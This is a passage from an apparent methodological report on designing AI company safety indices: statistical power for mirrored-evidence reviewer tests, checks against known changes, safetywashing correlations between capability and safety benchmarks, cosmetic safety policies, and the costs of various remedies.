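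The 0.72 is the average of the two recognition rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.842 corresponds to the 80% chance. Seven reviewers, as many as the AI Safety Index had in Summer 2026, could produce enough gradings with 16 pairs of files. If each reviewer were shown eight pairs as improvements and eight as deteriorations, there would be 56 gradings per direction.

The 56 gradings provide less information than 56 independent ones would, because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Suppose two gradings by the same reviewer in the same direction have a correlation of 0.1, while those in opposite directions are unrelated. The effective number of gradings is then 56 / (1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 33, and the chance of detecting the gap drops to about 59%. Adding reviewers helps much more than adding files. Twelve reviewers would be enough if each graded eight pairs in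 each direction, but seven reviewers would each need to grade about 31.

A smaller asymmetry would be much harder to find. If reviewers recognised 84% of deteriorations and 74% of improvements, the makers would need about 260 gradings per direction to detect the difference, even if all were independent. Finding no difference would therefore rule out only a large asymmetry. Comparing how far the grades moved, as well as whether they moved, would use more of the information in the grades.

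The test also needs some pairs in which nothing important changed. Reviewers may grade whatever they read second more harshly, which would make improvements look smaller and deteriorations look larger. If so, the unchanged companies would lose points too.

Hiding the names prevents the test from showing whether reviewers give less credit to companies they distrust. A second round with names would help, but reviewers would then often know the true order. The makers also can't mirror some changes, such as a broken pledge, so the test works better for practices than for trust.

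### Checks against known changes

Mirrored files test how reviewers read evidence, but not how an index's makers collect it. To test the whole process, someone outside the scoring team should list real improvements and declines before the scores come out, then check which ones the index registered. The list could include the weakened pledges to pause development as a decline, and the 40-fold rise in the effort experts needed to break a model's safeguards as an improvement. The improvements and declines should be as similar in size as possible, or the test will only show that large changes are easier to notice.

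Such a list would probably be short. If an index registered nine of ten declines and six of ten improvements, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. Small samples can mislead, as Wang, Han and colleagues found when they compared two safety benchmarks. Among seven models, those that did better on one benchmark tended to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models there was almost no relationship (+0.02). AI scorecards often cover about seven companies, so their makers should combine results from several editions.

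Index makers could also predict scores from observable facts, as Weitzel and colleagues did for democracy. But they trained their model on decades of earlier scores for 167 countries, and AI indices have only a few editions. The method may become useful later if index makers start recording simple facts now, such as whether an outside group tested a model before its release.

### Would easier credit reward cosmetic safety work?

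Some people will object that an index quick to credit improvement encourages companies to improve only in appearance. Companies could publish impressive policies and choose tests that make their models look safer than they are, which would raise the score without reducing the danger.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied one form of this problem in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They used 12 capability benchmarks to give each of 26 chat models a capability score, then calculated how closely that score correlated with results on various safety benchmarks. In the table, higher safety results are better, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on that safety benchmark.

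| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

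An index built from the first three benchmarks would have tended to rise as models became more capable, even if nobody had worked on safety, while one built from the last three would have tended to fall. An index's makers could therefore have largely decided the direction of the trend by choosing the tests. Ren and colleagues recommend that every safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

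In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. If a company's new model has higher BBQ accuracy than its last one, it may only be better at reasoning.

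Sometimes the metric matters more than the benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues found that balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that models recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Index makers therefore need to check this correlation for the exact metric they plan to use.

A high correlation doesn't prove that an improvement is false, though. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, even though they could do more harm in the wrong hands. If a medical chatbot makes fewer dangerous mistakes because it knows more, its users are safer. A risk index should count that gain, while an index of companies' safety efforts should compare the model with others of similar capability.

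Policies can be cosmetic too. The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that such commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. One of its examples is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group says this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's own framework, and it lists the release as a case of evading the rules. An index that scored only the framework would have missed this alleged violation.

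The objection is therefore a good reason to require evidence of conduct, but not to require more proof of improvement than of deterioration. A stricter standard for improvement would also deny credit to companies that had really improved, while a company with an empty policy could still keep the points it already had. On the audit scale above, a company gains 25 points for making a promise and loses the same 25 for breaking it. Most of the score depends on completed audits.

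Some gaming would remain, since companies can see from a published scale which steps are easiest. Index makers can limit it by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret, as Gray Swan does.

### What the remedies cost

Other organisations already use several of these remedies, but the most direct tests of directional asymmetry are still only proposals for AI indices.

| Remedy | Who has tried it | Main cost |
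|---|---|---|
| Defined ends for each scale | SaferAI | Foreseeing future practices |
| Separate scores for capability and safeguards | Concordia AI | A more complicated headline |
| Margins of error | Transparency International, World Bank | Fewer changes to report |
| Overlap scoring | *AIR-BENCH Live*, V-Dem | Scoring some cases twice |
| Anchoring vignettes | V-Dem | Writing and testing fictional cases |
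| Time limits on credit and blame | Proposed | Collecting fresh evidence for every edition |
| Blind rescoring | Proposed | Extra grading in every edition |
| Mirrored evidence files | Proposed | Many hours of expert time |
| List of known changes | Proposed | An outside team and several editions |

Overlap scoring takes little extra work when a computer does it, but a lot when people do. To do it for the 2025 revision, the Stanford transparency team would have had to score 91 old indicators for nine companies, or 819 extra decisions, with two people on each. Scoring a random sample of 30 old indicators would have cut this to 270 decisions but given a less precise estimate. The companies would also have had to answer both the old and the new questions.

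Some index makers choose to give up comparability. The Good Country Index, which ranks countries by what they contribute to the rest of the world, replaces its data whenever it finds better data. It warns readers that a country's rank may move for that reason alone, and calls this "a worthwhile price to pay" for constant improvement. This is reasonable for an index that describes the present, as long as nobody reports its movements as trends.

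Reviewers' time is probably the tightest limit. If the Future of Life Institute had each reviewer grade two fictional companies in all six domains, each reviewer would give 12 grades on top of a maximum of 54. The mirrored test would take longer. With 16 changed pairs and four unchanged ones, each reviewer would read 40 files. At 20 minutes per file, that is about 13 hours per reviewer and 93 hours for a panel of seven, plus the time to prepare the files.

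Index makers with little money could start by publishing their indicator scores and margins of error, which requires hardly any new evidence, and could add two or three old files to each round of grading. They don't need to repeat the mirrored test in every edition. Several index makers could also run one together to get the dozen or more reviewers it needs.
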